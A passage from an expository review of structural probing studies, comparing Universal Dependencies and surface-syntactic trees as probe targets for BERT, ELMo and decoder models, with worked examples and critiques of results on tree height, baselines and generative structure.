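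When several function words depend on one content word in UD, the converter has to guess the order in which they combine with it. By default, it assumes that the closest function word combines first. This works for "would have left" but not for German sentences in which one auxiliary stands before the verb and the other after it, as in *wird … erhalten haben* ("will have received"). *Wird* should be the root, but the converter can't determine this from UD's flat structure alone.

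Gerdes and colleagues tested the conversion in 2018 by turning 122 UD treebanks into SUD and back. In the median treebank, 98.8% of words had their original head after the round trip, but for Yoruba only 85.0% did. The SUD trees in between could still be wrong, because an edge that both conversions wrongly leave unchanged also counts as a success.

The result shows that the two schemes contain nearly the same information about most sentences. However, the converter relies on edge labels and word classes, which are missing from the table of distances that a structural probe learns to reproduce. The two schemes can therefore differ much more as probe targets than the success of the conversion suggests.

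### One sentence under both schemes

"The dog has slept in the house" contains an auxiliary and a preposition, so both of these differences affect its tree.

| Word | Head in UD | Head in SUD | Depth in UD | Depth in SUD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The | dog | dog | 2 | 2 |
| dog | slept | has | 1 | 1 |
| has | slept | none (root) | 1 | 0 |
| slept | none (root) | has | 0 | 1 |
| in | house | slept | 2 | 2 |
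| the | house | house | 2 | 4 |
| house | slept | in | 1 | 3 |

If we ignore edge direction, the UD and SUD trees share four of their six edges: "The" with "dog", "has" with "slept", "in" with "house", and "the" with "house". The other two edges join "slept" to "dog" and to "house" in UD, while in SUD they join "dog" to "has" and "slept" to "in".

The two trees agree much less on heads. If we count the root as a choice of head, only the two articles, out of seven words, have the same head in both trees. The edges between "has" and "slept" and between "in" and "house" are in both trees but point in opposite directions, which accounts for four of the five differences. The fifth is "dog", which attaches to a different verb in each tree. A probe that reproduced the SUD tree would therefore have a UUAS of 67% against the UD tree but a UAS of only 29%.

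The SUD tree also depends on where "in the house" attaches. When SUD reverses the edge between "has" and "slept", the subject moves to the auxiliary because the two agree ("the dog has", "the dogs have"), while objects and other complements stay with the main verb. The treatment of modifiers such as "in the house" has changed. The 2018 paper attached all modifiers to the auxiliary for simplicity, which would put "in" under "has". The converter described in 2021 uses word order to choose where they attach. The table follows the SUD tree that Kulmizev and colleagues show for a similar sentence, where "from the room" attaches to "chased" and not to "has".

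UD and SUD sometimes give a sentence the same tree. They do so for the Finnish sentence from the first section, which has no function words and therefore no dependencies to reverse.

### Each target needs its own baseline

The linear chain's UUAS is the share of the tree's edges that join neighbouring words. In the example, three of the six UD edges do so, compared with five of the six SUD edges. The sixth SUD edge joins "in" and "house", which have an article between them.

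UD's edges are longer here because English function words often stand between the content words they connect. UD links "slept" directly to "house", skipping "in" and "the", and links "dog" to "slept", skipping "has". SUD connects these words through "has" and "in", so each step is shorter. The six edges span a total of ten positions in UD and seven in SUD.

Distances show the same pattern. The table below gives the distance Spearman correlation for each pair, computed for each word and averaged over the seven words.

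| Comparison | Shared edges | Distance Spearman |
|---|---|---|
| Linear chain and UD tree | 3 of 6 | 0.60 |
| Linear chain and SUD tree | 5 of 6 | 0.90 |
| UD tree and SUD tree | 4 of 6 | 0.75 |

For this sentence, the SUD tree is closer to plain word order than it is to the UD tree.

Suppose a probe finds five of the six edges under each scheme. Its UUAS is 83% both times, but it beats the chain by 33 points under UD and only matches it under SUD. A probe might also score higher on SUD than on UD only because word order alone predicts SUD edges better, and a researcher who compared the raw scores would wrongly conclude that the vectors fit SUD better.

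The size of the gap depends on the details of the scheme. If "in" depended on "has", as in the 2018 version of SUD, the chain would match four SUD edges instead of five. The chain also matches four edges under a scheme that makes prepositions heads but keeps auxiliaries as dependents, such as basic SD. The choice of scheme may partly explain why the chain scored higher on the SD trees of the 2019 experiment than on the English UD trees of Chi and colleagues. The sentences were different too, so we can't tell how much of the difference in scores comes from the scheme.

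One short sentence can also exaggerate the effect. In the English Web Treebank, the average dependency length is 3.13 positions in UD and 2.94 in SUD, a much smaller difference than in the example. It is safest to compute the chain's score separately for each treebank and scheme.

An untrained BiLSTM would probably also score higher on a target that is closer to word order, because the random BiLSTM of 2019 produced mostly simple deviations from the chain. A baseline computed on UD trees can't be reused for SUD trees.

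### Does measuring distance avoid the choice of head?

Hewitt and Manning's claim that distances help to avoid arbitrary decisions about heads, mentioned in the first section, covers prepositions, determiners and auxiliaries.

The claim is right about the direction of a single edge. The distance between "has" and "slept" is 1 whichever is the head. If SUD made "has" the root and left the other words attached as they were, all 21 distances in the sentence would stay the same.

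But changing the head usually moves other words too. Once "has" is the head, the subject attaches to "has" instead of "slept". Once "in" is the head of its phrase, "in" replaces "house" as the word attached to "slept". These moves change 14 of the 21 distances. In the table, "The" is the first word of the sentence and "the" is the sixth.

| Change from UD to SUD | Pairs, with their distances in UD and SUD |
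|---|---|
| One edge shorter | The–has (3, 2); dog–has (2, 1); has–in (3, 2); slept–in (2, 1) |
| One edge longer | The–slept (2, 3); dog–slept (1, 2); has–the (3, 4); has–house (2, 3); slept–the (2, 3); slept–house (1, 2) |
| Two edges longer | The–the (4, 6); The–house (3, 5); dog–the (3, 5); dog–house (2, 4) |

Each reversal moves the function word one edge closer to the words that have to reattach to the phrase, and moves the content word one edge further from them. Words that stay attached to the content word move with it, as "the" does with "house". "Dog" and "house" are two edges further apart because both reversals lie on the path between them. For "dog" and "in", the two effects cancel out, so the distance is 3 in both trees.

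Treating determiners as heads would also change the tree. If "the" were the head of "the house" in the SUD tree, "house" would be two edges from "in" instead of one. If both articles were heads, the chain would still have five matching edges, but it would gain the edge between "in" and "the" and lose the one between "dog" and "has".

In coordination, UD and SUD can differ in which words they connect, rather than in the direction of an edge. In "He came home, took a shower and went to bed", UD attaches "went" to "came", while SUD attaches it to "took". As a result, "came" and "went" are one edge apart in UD and two in SUD.

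Depths are counted from the root, so they depend on which word is the head. Four of the seven depths in the example change, and "house" moves from depth 1 to depth 3. The depth probe from the same 2019 paper is therefore fully subject to the decisions that the distance probe was meant to avoid. So is any method that uses predicted depths to find the direction of edges, including that of Kulmizev and colleagues.

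Hewitt and Manning's claim is best read as a comparison. Distances are less sensitive to the choice of scheme than heads are, since the two trees share four of six edges but only two of seven head choices. But the choice still affects distances. The distances in the two trees, both correct analyses of the same sentence, have a Spearman correlation of 0.75, lower than the 0.85 that BERT-base reached against its annotated trees in 2019. The comparison is loose, because the first figure comes from one sentence and the second is an average over a treebank.

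The probe's matrix can also compensate for some of the difference between schemes. Suppose a model places "slept" at (0, 0), "in" at (1, 0) and "house" at (1, 1). The squared distances are 1 from "slept" to "in", 1 from "in" to "house", and 2 from "slept" to "house", as in the SUD tree. The linear map that turns (x, y) into (x, x − y) leaves "slept" in place and swaps the positions of "in" and "house". The squared distance from "slept" is now 1 to "house" and 2 to "in", as in the UD tree.

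A single matrix could do this for many sentences if the model used the same directions for prepositions and their nouns each time. A probe trained on UD trees could then score well on vectors arranged according to SUD, and vice versa. So even if a probe scores highly on one scheme, the vectors may fit the other just as well, and testing this requires training a separate probe on each scheme.

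## Do models fit Universal Dependencies better than its surface-syntactic alternative?

Kulmizev and colleagues (2020) trained separate probes on UD and SUD trees and found that, on average across 13 languages, the probes recovered UD trees slightly more accurately from both multilingual BERT and ELMo. UD's lead was largest in languages where SUD makes the trees much taller, so the advantage may come from the probe's difficulty with tall trees rather than from how the networks arrange their vectors.

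### The comparison

Kulmizev and colleagues used UD treebanks and their automatic conversions to SUD, so the two probes for each language had the same sentences and vectors but different trees. The vectors came from mBERT, which covers all 13 languages, and from 13 ELMo models, each trained on 20 million words of one language.

The researchers trained probes on each layer and on an average of all layers with learned weights. They combined the distance and depth probes' predictions into directed trees and scored the trees by UAS.

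BERT's scores reached 79 in some languages, while ELMo's highest was 65, for Hindi. The best single layers were 7 and 8 in BERT and 2 in ELMo, but the weighted average of the layers usually scored higher.

Averaged over the languages, UD scores higher than the surface-syntactic scheme from layer 3 onward in BERT and layer 2 onward in ELMo. In BERT, the difference is 3 points at layer 7 and 4 points in the weighted average. The difference in the weighted average is statistically significant for both networks (Wilcoxon signed-rank test).

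The lead averages 4 points but varies widely between languages. The table orders the languages by how much taller their trees are under SUD. Tree height is the greatest depth of any word in the tree. The last column gives what the paper reports about BERT.

| Language | Adpositions (% of words) | Mean height, UD → SUD | Mean dependency length, UD → SUD | Higher score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Japanese | 25 | 4.40 → 8.18 | 2.49 → 2.08 | UD, by 10 points or more |
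| Hindi | 22 | 4.25 → 7.41 | 3.44 → 3.05 | UD, clearly |
| Arabic | 15 | 7.20 → 9.82 | 4.17 → 3.92 | Not singled out |
| Chinese | 5 | 4.30 → 6.56 | 3.72 → 3.74 | UD, 51 to 46 |
| Hebrew | 14 | 5.07 → 7.30 | 3.76 → 3.53 | UD, clearly |
| Italian | 14 | 4.21 → 6.28 | 3.30 → 3.12 | UD, by 10 points or more |
| English | 8 | 3.48 → 5.11 | 3.13 → 2.94 | Not singled out |
| Swedish | 12 | 3.50 → 5.02 | 3.14 → 2.98 | Not singled out |
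| Russian | 10 | 4.21 → 5.24 | 3.28 → 3.13 | UD, 71 to 69 |
| Finnish | 2 | 3.42 → 4.22 | 2.98 → 2.91 | SUD slightly, or neither |
| Basque | 2 | 3.49 → 4.18 | 2.99 → 2.90 | SUD |
| Turkish | 3 | 3.01 → 3.37 | 2.21 → 2.12 | Contradictory |
| Korean | 2 | 3.86 → 4.07 | 2.20 → 2.17 | Neither |

(Adpositions are prepositions and postpositions.)

The paper contradicts itself on Turkish. The main results and the error analysis both place it with Basque among the languages that fit SUD better, while the conclusion lists Turkish, Finnish and Korean as having no clear preference. The section on treebank size gives Turkish scores of 52 for UD and 43 for SUD, which would be one of the largest UD leads in the study. The appendix shows its results only as charts, so it has no exact scores to check these against. The 43 is probably a mistake, since no other statement in the paper fits it and the two schemes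 give Turkish trees of almost the same height.

The disagreement about Finnish is smaller and may come from the choice of layer. In Basque, Turkish and Finnish, SUD's advantage was largest in BERT's first four layers and last two. At layers 7 and 8, where the probes were most accurate, the advantage was minimal for Basque and Turkish and had almost disappeared for Finnish. Basque is therefore the only language the paper consistently describes as fitting SUD better.

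### Treebank size and difficulty for a parser

The treebanks range from 3,664 sentences for Turkish to 48,814 for Russian. Kulmizev and colleagues cut all of them to 3,664 sentences and retrained the probes. Scores fell somewhat for the largest treebanks in some layers, but the gap between UD and SUD hardly changed, so a shortage of training sentences does not explain why SUD scores lower.

SUD trees might also be harder to predict by any method. To test this, the researchers trained full parsers on both schemes with UDify, the system from *75 Languages, 1 Model*, which adjusts BERT's own weights. The average UAS was 89.9 for UD and 89.6 for SUD. SUD was slightly ahead when the edge labels also had to be correct, at 86.8 to 86.5. Neither difference was statistically significant.

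Kulmizev and colleagues conclude that learnability does not explain UD's lead. This holds for a parser like theirs, which scores each possible pair of head and dependent directly. It doesn't have to reproduce the distance between words at opposite ends of the tree, so a tall tree gives it no extra numbers to fit. A structural probe has to fit the distance between every pair of words, as well as each word's depth. SUD trees could therefore be as easy as UD trees for the parser but harder for the probe.

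The researchers also checked whether languages with higher parser scores had higher probe scores. The correlation was significant at every BERT layer except layer 1, and it was stronger for UD. They count this as support for their main finding but acknowledge that it is indirect. The stronger correlation shows that the probe and parser rankings of the languages are more alike under UD, which could be true even if BERT's vectors fit both schemes equally well.

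### Which words lose their heads

The error analysis divides the scores by part of speech. UD scored higher for almost every word class in both networks. The exceptions were pronouns and, in ELMo only, verbs and a rare class for unclassifiable words. UD's lead was largest for function words, such as adpositions, auxiliaries, subordinating conjunctions and determiners.

UD's advantage on adpositions is partly a result of the annotation rules. In "the dog chased the cat from the room", UD attaches "from" to "room", which is nearby and easy to find. SUD attaches "from" to "chased", so the probe has to determine whether the phrase belongs to the verb or to "cat". Under UD, the probe has to make the same decision when it attaches "room". If this were the whole explanation, SUD would lose points on prepositions and gain about as many on nouns, since each noun's head would be the preposition before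 it, which is easy to find. But Kulmizev and colleagues found that nouns also scored higher under UD.

Determiners are more puzzling because UD and SUD both attach "the" to its noun. The probe still found this head less often under SUD, so the choice of scheme affects even edges that are the same in both trees. This could happen because the probe fits the whole tree at once. In "The dog has slept in the house", the second "the" has depth 2 in UD and depth 4 in SUD. The probe finds its head only if it predicts that "house" is shallower than "the" and closer to it than any other word shallower than "the". If the probe's predictions become less reliable further from the root, it will miss the article's head more often in the taller SUD tree.

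The languages in which models clearly fit UD better tend to have a larger share of adpositions. The share is at least 14% in Hebrew, Hindi, Italian and Japanese, which all show a clear lead for UD, but at most 3% in Basque, Finnish and Turkish, which do not. Chinese is the exception, with a clear lead for UD but only 5% adpositions. Korean has few adpositions partly because its treebank does not always separate function words from the content words they belong to.

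### Tree height

Tree height accounts for the Chinese exception. Chinese trees are on average 2.26 levels taller in SUD than in UD, a larger increase than in Hebrew or Italian. Across all 13 languages, the mean height is 4.20 in UD and 5.91 in SUD. The increase in height correlates with UD's lead in UAS at 0.82, so it statistically accounts for about two thirds of the variation in that lead between languages.

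The rest of the error analysis fits this pattern. The probes were equally accurate for both schemes in sentences of up to ten words, but their accuracy fell faster for SUD as sentences got longer. They were slightly more accurate for SUD near the root of the tree and less accurate further down.

Arabic and Italian don't fit the pattern well. Arabic has the third-largest increase in tree height, yet Kulmizev and colleagues do not list it among the languages with a clear lead for UD. Italian has a smaller increase but one of the largest leads. Arabic trees are already very tall in UD, so a few more levels may matter less, but this is hard to test with only 13 languages.

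### Should shorter dependencies have helped SUD?

Kulmizev and colleagues found no significant correlation between the difference in dependency length between UD and SUD and the difference in UAS. SUD's edges join words that are slightly closer together, 3.00 positions apart on average compared with 3.14 in UD, so word order alone predicts them better, which might have raised SUD's score.

Edge length and tree height are difficult to separate because the same change to the tree affects both. When SUD makes a function word the head, the edges get shorter, but the tree gets an extra level. In "The dog has slept in the house", the average tree distance between two words rises from 2.2 in UD to 2.7 in SUD. Across the 13 treebanks, the increase in height and the decrease in length have a correlation of about 0.79, based on the averages in the table. Japanese and Hindi have the largest changes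 on both measures.

Scoring by UAS also removes some of SUD's expected advantage, because UAS takes the direction of each edge into account. In the example, a chain has a much higher UUAS under SUD, but a chain in which each word depends on the next gets three of the seven heads right under both schemes. All three UD edges between neighbours point that way, but two of the five SUD edges between neighbours, has–slept and slept–in, point the other way. To benefit from the short edges, a probe also has to predict which of two neighbours is shallower.

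The paper reports only directed scores. Comparing UUAS as well would show how the distance probes perform without the depth probes. If SUD matched or exceeded UD on UUAS, its lower UAS would be due to the depth predictions.

### Is it a preference?

Kulmizev and colleagues write that the models "exhibit a preference for UD over SUD". A network doesn't choose between annotation schemes, so this can only mean that one kind of probe recovers UD trees more accurately than SUD trees. The difference could come from the vectors, or it could appear with any vectors because UD's flatter trees are easier for the probe to recover.

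The correlation with tree height doesn't show whether BERT's vectors are arranged like UD trees or the probe simply has trouble with tall trees. Trouble with tall trees would make UD lead most in the languages where SUD adds the most height. UD would also lead most in those languages if the vectors were arranged like UD trees, because the added height is a measure of how much the SUD trees differ from the UD trees. In Korean, the two schemes give nearly the same trees, so neither could lead by much under either explanation.

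Sentences whose UD and SUD trees differ but have the same height would be more informative. In "She has slept", UD attaches "she" and "has" to "slept", while SUD attaches "she" and "slept" to "has". Both trees have height 1. If UD still scored higher on a large set of such sentences, height could not be the reason. Kulmizev and colleagues plot the difference in score against the difference in height for individual sentences, but don't give a separate score for those with equal height.

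An untrained network would be another useful comparison, and the study does not report one. Suppose a trained network scores 70 on UD and 66 on SUD. If the same network with random weights scored 45 and 41, training would add 25 points under both schemes, and the 4-point lead would come from the trees and the probe. If the random network scored 42 on UD and 46 on SUD, training would add 28 points for UD and only 20 for SUD. UD would then fit what the network has learned better than the raw scores suggest. (All of these scores are invented.)

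The second outcome is quite possible. The study's closest thing to an untrained baseline is ELMo's layer 0, whose vectors contain no context. In ELMo, UD's average lead appears only at layer 2, and in BERT it is also missing from the lowest layers. The trees are equally tall at every layer, so height does not give UD the lead with every set of vectors. However, a probe on these lower layers probably recovers mostly short, easy edges, and SUD has more of those. Height may matter only when the vectors contain enough information for the probe to recover the lower parts of the tree.

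An untrained baseline would show how much of the 4 points is there before the network has learned anything. It wouldn't fully settle the question, because a probe's trouble with height could increase as the vectors improve.

### Trees from BERT without a target

If the probe and its training trees complicate the comparison, one solution is to extract a tree without them. *Perturbed Masking* does this by measuring the impact of one word on another in three steps:

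1. Replace the first word with a mask and record BERT's vector at that position.
2. Mask the second word as well and record the vector at the first position again.
3. Take the distance between the two vectors as the second word's impact on the first.

Repeating this for every ordered pair gives a table of impacts, and a parsing algorithm finds the tree that fits the table best. The researchers use UD trees only to give the algorithm the correct root and to score its output.

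The resulting trees agree with UD much better under a score that allows some differences in the choice of head. The table gives results on PUD, an English UD treebank. The baseline is a chain in which each word depends on the next. The third score, neutral edge direction (NED), counts a predicted head as correct if it is the word's annotated head, the head of that head, or one of the word's dependents.

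| Score on PUD | Trees from BERT | Chain |
|---|---|---|
| UAS | 41.7 | 35.0 |
| UUAS | 52.1 | 39.9 |
| NED | 69.6 | 41.2 |

The sentence "It closed on Sunday", from the paper, illustrates how UAS differs from the more lenient scores, UUAS and NED. In the tree from BERT, "on" is the head of "Sunday", as in SUD, whereas in UD "Sunday" is the head of "on". If "on" depends on "closed", both words have the wrong head under UAS. The edge between "on" and "Sunday" is correct under UUAS, and both attachments are correct under NED.

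BERT's trees score 27.9 points higher on NED than on UAS, while the chain scores only 6.2 points higher. A different rule for choosing heads could therefore produce many of the disagreements between BERT's trees and UD. Some may be SUD-like analyses and others plain errors. The paper doesn't report how many there are of each, and its dependency experiments score trees only against UD. Scoring the same trees against SUD would be a simple way to find out.

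The example seems to conflict with the 2020 probing results, but a word can have a large impact without being a head. In "It closed on ___", the preposition strongly restricts which word can fill the gap, so masking it should change BERT's vector for the gap a lot, whatever tree BERT represents, if any. *Perturbed Masking* also goes too far in concluding that BERT "has learned its own syntax". The scores show only that the impacts partly agree with human annotation, and the disagreements could have many causes.

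The parsing algorithm also contributes to the result. The best scores came from the Eisner algorithm, which allows no crossing edges and so suits English. With the Chu-Liu-Edmonds algorithm, which allows them, the UAS on PUD fell to 33.2, below the chain's 35.0. BERT with random weights scored only 10.2 with the same method, so the algorithm can't produce good trees on its own. But the trained network's lead over the chain depends on the ban on crossing edges, which the network did not learn.

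Niu, Lu and colleagues (2022), in *Using Roark-Hollingshead Distance to Probe BERT’s Syntactic Competence*, made a similar objection to the earlier paper's other experiment, which used the impacts to divide sentences into nested phrases. The baseline there is a right-branching tree, which repeatedly splits off the first word of what remains. The scores are F1, which combines the share of predicted phrases that are correct with the share of annotated phrases that the method finds.

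| Trees | Short *Wall Street Journal* sentences | Standard test set |
|---|---|---|
| From BERT's impacts | 58.0 | 42.1 |
| Right-branching | 56.7 | 39.8 |
| Same algorithm, random vectors | 51.6 | 29.7 |

On the short sentences, BERT's vectors improve on random ones by only 6.4 points. Niu and colleagues attribute the random vectors' score to the algorithm's assumptions about tree shape. They also found that BERT's trees resembled right-branching trees more than the annotated ones. They expected words to have less impact on each other when they belong to different phrases, but the correlations were weak and had the wrong sign.

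The method and the right-branching baseline nearly tie overall, but their results differ by phrase type. In the original results on the standard test set, the method found 44.6% of noun phrases, compared with 25.0% for right-branching trees, but only 47.0% of verb phrases, compared with 71.8%. So BERT does help, but not with every type of phrase. This criticism concerns phrases and does not directly refute the dependency results, but both experiments use the same impacts.

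### Edge labels and semantic roles

UD and SUD also differ in how they label edges. In their 2020 study of mBERT, Chi and colleagues also examined these labels. They used a structural probe to map the vectors of each head and dependent, then subtracted one from the other. When they plotted the differences, edges with the same UD label tended to cluster, even across languages, although the probe had been trained on distances without the labels.

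This is good evidence that mBERT's vectors distinguish relations such as subject and object in a similar way across languages, but weaker evidence that they fit UD better than SUD. UD trees supplied both the pairs of words and the distances used to train the probe, and the two schemes agree about most subjects and objects. Chi and colleagues did not test SUD pairs such as a verb and its preposition, which might form equally clear clusters.

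In *A Matter of Framing*, Kuznetsov and Gurevych (2020) compared annotation schemes for semantic roles, which describe who did what to whom. In "Mary bought a book", Mary is "Arg0" in PropBank, "Agent" in VerbNet and "Buyer" in FrameNet. PropBank's roles are close to syntax, while FrameNet's depend on the type of situation. They used English and German texts annotated in all three schemes, so differences between the texts could not affect the comparison.

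Their probe predicts a role from mBERT's vectors for a verb and one of its arguments. It learns how much weight to give each layer, and they compared these weights with those for simpler tasks, such as predicting a word's part of speech. They found that how a probe weights the layers depends on the scheme in linguistically meaningful ways. The method even detected differences between the English and German versions of the same scheme.

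Comparing layers rather than accuracy avoids one problem. The English data had 5 roles in PropBank, 23 in VerbNet and 189 in FrameNet, so equal accuracy would not mean an equal fit. The number of roles is a confound, much like tree height in the comparison of UD and SUD. It may also affect the layer weights, because a probe may need different information to distinguish 189 roles than to distinguish 5.

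### What a comparison of schemes can answer

Kulmizev and Nivre (2021), who had both worked on the 2020 comparison, wrote about it more cautiously in *Schrödinger's Tree*. They call it preliminary and "a cautionary tale in tree-based probing", and attribute its results to a mixture of tree shape, the probe, how treebanks divide text into words, and morphology. They do not suggest that UD is the grammar inside BERT, and they ask whether other plausible trees could be recovered just as accurately.

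Other things being equal, they recommend methods that assume no particular trees, because results from a treebank hold only if its trees describe the syntax correctly. But they don't want to give up treebanks, since some results can't be obtained without them. They also consider trees from different theories not strictly comparable, because conversion between them is usually heuristic and loses information.

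Kulmizev and Nivre also separate three questions that researchers studying syntax in language models tend to mix up: whether a model does learn some aspect of syntax, whether it can, and whether it needs to in order to do its task. The comparison of UD and SUD addresses the first question, since it measured how well the vectors of mBERT and ELMo, as trained, fit each scheme. Even a large, well-controlled lead for UD would leave open whether another network could arrange its vectors like SUD trees, and whether a model needs UD-like structure to predict words.

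Their warning about averages also applies here. They cite work on parsers that had respectable overall scores but got almost nothing right on certain long-distance constructions. The version published in 2022, *Schrödinger's tree*, adds that a probe's score mostly reflects easy, local constructions, while complex ones reveal more about hierarchical structure. A 4-point difference in UAS could come from thousands of articles and prepositions, and the two schemes could still be equally good or equally bad for relative clauses.

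### Newer models

All the comparisons of schemes described so far use BERT and ELMo, from 2018. Nobody appears to have published a similar comparison of UD and SUD probes for the large decoder models of 2024 to 2026, though a small study would be easy to miss. Chen and Chin trained their 13 probes only on UD trees. *AfriSUD* (2026), a collection of SUD treebanks for African languages, tests language models by giving them a sentence's words and asking for the SUD analysis. This measures what a model can produce when prompted, which may differ from what a probe can recover from its vectors.

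The 2020 result may not hold for decoder models, whose vectors contain no information about later words. In UD, English function words usually come before their heads. In "The dog has slept in the house", five of the six words that have a head come before it in UD, compared with three in SUD. The distance probe can still find such an edge from the later word's vector. The depth probe uses only one vector at a time, so it would have to predict the depth of "in" before the model has processed "house". Directed scores might therefore favour SUD in an English decoder, even if distances favour UD.

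*AfriSUD* could also help test the effect of tree height, because its treebanks share one annotation scheme but have trees of very different shapes. The mean depth is 12.9 in the Kinyarwanda treebank and 4.4 in that of Nyankole, another Bantu language, although the average dependency is about two positions long in both. If tall trees are hard for structural probes, they should score much lower on Kinyarwanda than on Nyankole, after controlling for differences in sentence length and in how well the model handles each language.

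## Do models encode structure that a Universal Dependencies target leaves out?

UD and SUD attach words differently, but in both schemes a tree contains only the sentence's words and the edges between them. Many linguists use richer trees that also contain phrases, silent elements and several layers per clause. Three studies from 2025 and 2026 report that probes trained on dependency trees respond to some of this extra structure, but one of their main results may come from the dependency trees themselves.

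### What dependency trees omit

The phrase-structure tree of "the dog chased the cat from the room" contains six phrases of more than one word: the whole sentence, "the dog", "the cat", "from the room", "the room", and the verb phrase "chased the cat from the room". A dependency tree has no nodes for phrases, but we can treat each word and everything below it as a phrase. The UD tree then contains four of the six. It lacks "the room" because "from" also depends on "room", and it lacks the verb phrase because the subject also depends on the verb.

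Arps, Samih and colleagues (2022) made the same comparison for the Penn Treebank in *Probing for Constituency Structure in Neural Language Models*. They found that 97% of the groups in its dependency trees were also phrases in its phrase-structure trees, but only 54% of the phrases were groups in the dependency trees.

Generative grammar, the family of theories that grew out of Noam Chomsky's work, adds unpronounced elements to a sentence's structure. In "What did she eat?", it places a silent copy of "what" after "eat", the usual position of an object. It also divides a clause into layers. A tense phrase contains the verb phrase, and a complementiser phrase, which has a place for a word like "that", contains the tense phrase. A clause inside another clause may have all of these layers or only some, so two clauses that look alike can have different numbers of layers.

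In *Evidence of Generative Syntax in Large Language Models*, Kennedy (2025) gives an example of what dependency trees can miss. "Do you know who stole the Crown Jewels?" and "Who do you know stole the Crown Jewels?" have the same dependency tree. The first asks whether you know who the thief is, while the second assumes that you do and asks for the name.

"They seemed to annoy him" and "They wanted to annoy him" also share a dependency tree. "Want" is a control verb, so its subject has a role with both verbs, and "they" do both the wanting and the annoying. "Seem" is a raising verb, so its subject has a role only with the lower verb, "annoy". We can say "There seemed to be a mouse stuck in the house" but not "There wanted to be a mouse stuck in the house", because "there" doesn't refer to anything that could want something. In the analysis Kennedy adopts, a control verb takes a full complementiser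 phrase with a silent subject, while a raising verb takes a smaller tense phrase.

### Probing for phrases

Arps and colleagues tested whether phrases can be recovered from BERT, RoBERTa, XLNet and DistilBERT. They converted the Penn Treebank's phrase-structure trees into labels for pairs of neighbouring words, and trained linear classifiers to predict these labels from the two words' vectors. One label is the type of the smallest phrase that contains both words, and another is the change in depth from the previous pair's phrase. The labels for "the dog chased the cat" are as follows.

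| Neighbouring words | Smallest phrase containing both | Change in depth |
|---|---|---|
| the, dog | noun phrase | (first pair) |
| dog, chased | sentence | one level up |
| chased, the | verb phrase | one level down |
| the, cat | noun phrase | one level down |

With a third label for phrases of a single word, these are enough to rebuild the tree. The trees from RoBERTa's vectors had a labelled F1 of 82.6, which counts a phrase as correct only if its type is also right. BERT's trees scored 80.4, and those from a BERT with random layers and trained embeddings scored 51.4. Training the layers therefore added 29.0 points. (The paper's figure of 31 points compares RoBERTa with the random BERT.)

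To check whether the classifiers relied on meaning, the researchers replaced two thirds of the words with others from the same grammatical contexts, which produced phrases such as "a Dutch snaking group". They then trained and tested RoBERTa's classifier on this text, where it had to name the smallest phrase containing two given words of a sentence. Its accuracy fell from 84.4% on the original text to 73.7%, but its lead over the random network hardly changed, going from 26.5 points to 25.2.

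Phrases add little information beyond a dependency target, though. In a dependency tree with labelled edges, we can usually find the verb phrase by taking the verb and all the words below it, then removing the subject. Arps and colleagues also deleted silent elements from the trees before training, so their results don't show whether models encode those elements.

### Holding the tree distance constant

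A silent element has no token, so it has no vector to probe. Kennedy also mentions that detailed generative annotation is expensive and that linguists disagree about the correct trees. To avoid these problems, she trains an ordinary structural probe on dependency trees and applies it to pairs of sentences in which two words have the same dependency distance but different generative structures. A perfect dependency probe would predict the same distance in both sentences. If the trained probe consistently predicts different distances, the vectors must differ in some way that the dependency tree doesn't record.

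That difference need not be syntactic. Different sentences have different vectors, and structural probes make many errors, which may be more common or larger in one type of sentence. The method therefore has to rule out non-syntactic causes of a consistent difference.

Kennedy generated 33,120 sentences from six raising verbs, six control verbs and 61 lower verbs. She trained probes on Penn Treebank dependencies for two sizes each of BERT, RoBERTa, GPT-2 and Qwen2.5, the largest with about 1.5 billion parameters. If control verbs take a larger clause than raising verbs do, their subject should be further from every word in that clause. The distance between the lower verb and its object should not change, since both are inside the clause. The table gives the average predictions from each model's best layer.

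| Pair, with an example | Tree distance | Control | Raising | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Subject and lower verb (they, annoy) | 2 | 2.04 | 1.82 | 0.00003 |
| Subject and "to" (they, to) | 3 | 2.86 | 2.74 | 0.035 |
| Subject and object (they, him) | 3 | 2.98 | 2.76 | below 0.001 |
| Lower verb and object (annoy, him) | 1 | 1.50 | 1.50 | 0.14 |

The averages match the prediction, with differences of 0.12 to 0.22 for the first three pairs and none for the last. The results for "to" are less convincing in individual models. The extra layer lies above "to" in the generative tree, so the distance from the subject to "to" should also increase. It increased significantly only in RoBERTa-large and the larger Qwen model, whereas the distances to the lower verb and the object increased significantly in seven of the eight models.

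Kennedy suggests that "to" behaves differently because it has almost no meaning. If so, the whole effect could be semantic. *Control and raising* (Abeillé, 2024) explains that Head-Driven Phrase Structure Grammar, a rival theory, treats the difference between the two kinds of verb as mainly semantic. In the raising sentence, "they" has a role only in relation to "annoy", which might bring the two words' vectors closer together. "To" assigns no role, so this explanation doesn't predict a change in its distance.

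Kennedy accepts that the extra semantic role of a control verb's subject might explain the result, but argues that this would still be a deeper linguistic property than a dependency tree contains. That conclusion is reasonable, but it is weaker than the claim that the models encode clause size. The two groups of verbs also differ in other ways. For example, "they wanted it" is a complete sentence, while "they seemed it" is not.

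### Questions with clauses of different sizes

Kennedy's other 2025 study, *Evidence of Hierarchically-Complex Syntactic Structure Within BERT's Word Representations*, used three types of question:

- "What did she see him eat?"
- "What did she expect him to eat?"
- "What did she think he ate?"

The lower clause is smallest in the first question and largest in the third. According to Kennedy's summary, the predicted distance between "what" and the lower verb increased with the size of the clause. Linear distance can't explain this increase, because "what" and the verb are six positions apart in the second question but only five in the third.

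Chen and Chin used the same three types of question to test 13 decoder models. They generated 1,000 triples from templates. The questions in each triple share "what", the lower subject and the lower verb, apart from changes of form such as "him" to "he". The lower clause has neither tense nor "to" in the first question (a bare clause), "to" in the second (an infinitival clause), and tense in the third (a finite clause).

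Their predictions are based on phases, the sections in which grammar builds a sentence in Chomsky's later theory. Once a phase is complete, the rest of the sentence can interact only with its edge, so "what" has to move to the front in steps, from edge to edge. The two kinds of phase in English are the complementiser phrase and a phrase built around the verb that also introduces its subject. By Chen and Chin's count, "what" crosses one phase boundary in the bare question, two in the infinitival one and three in the finite one.

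They trained their probes on the English Web Treebank and used them to measure two distances in each question, one from "what" to the lower subject and one from the lower subject to the lower verb. The effect of a clause type is its average predicted distance minus the average for the bare question. Each model's median effect is taken over the layers where the effect was statistically significant, and the table gives the range of these medians.

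| Pair | Finite minus bare | Infinitival minus bare |
|---|---|---|
| "What" and lower subject | +0.10 to +0.50 | Mostly positive in 10 models, near zero or slightly negative in 3 |
| Lower subject and lower verb | −0.10 to −0.29 | +0.08 to +0.31 |

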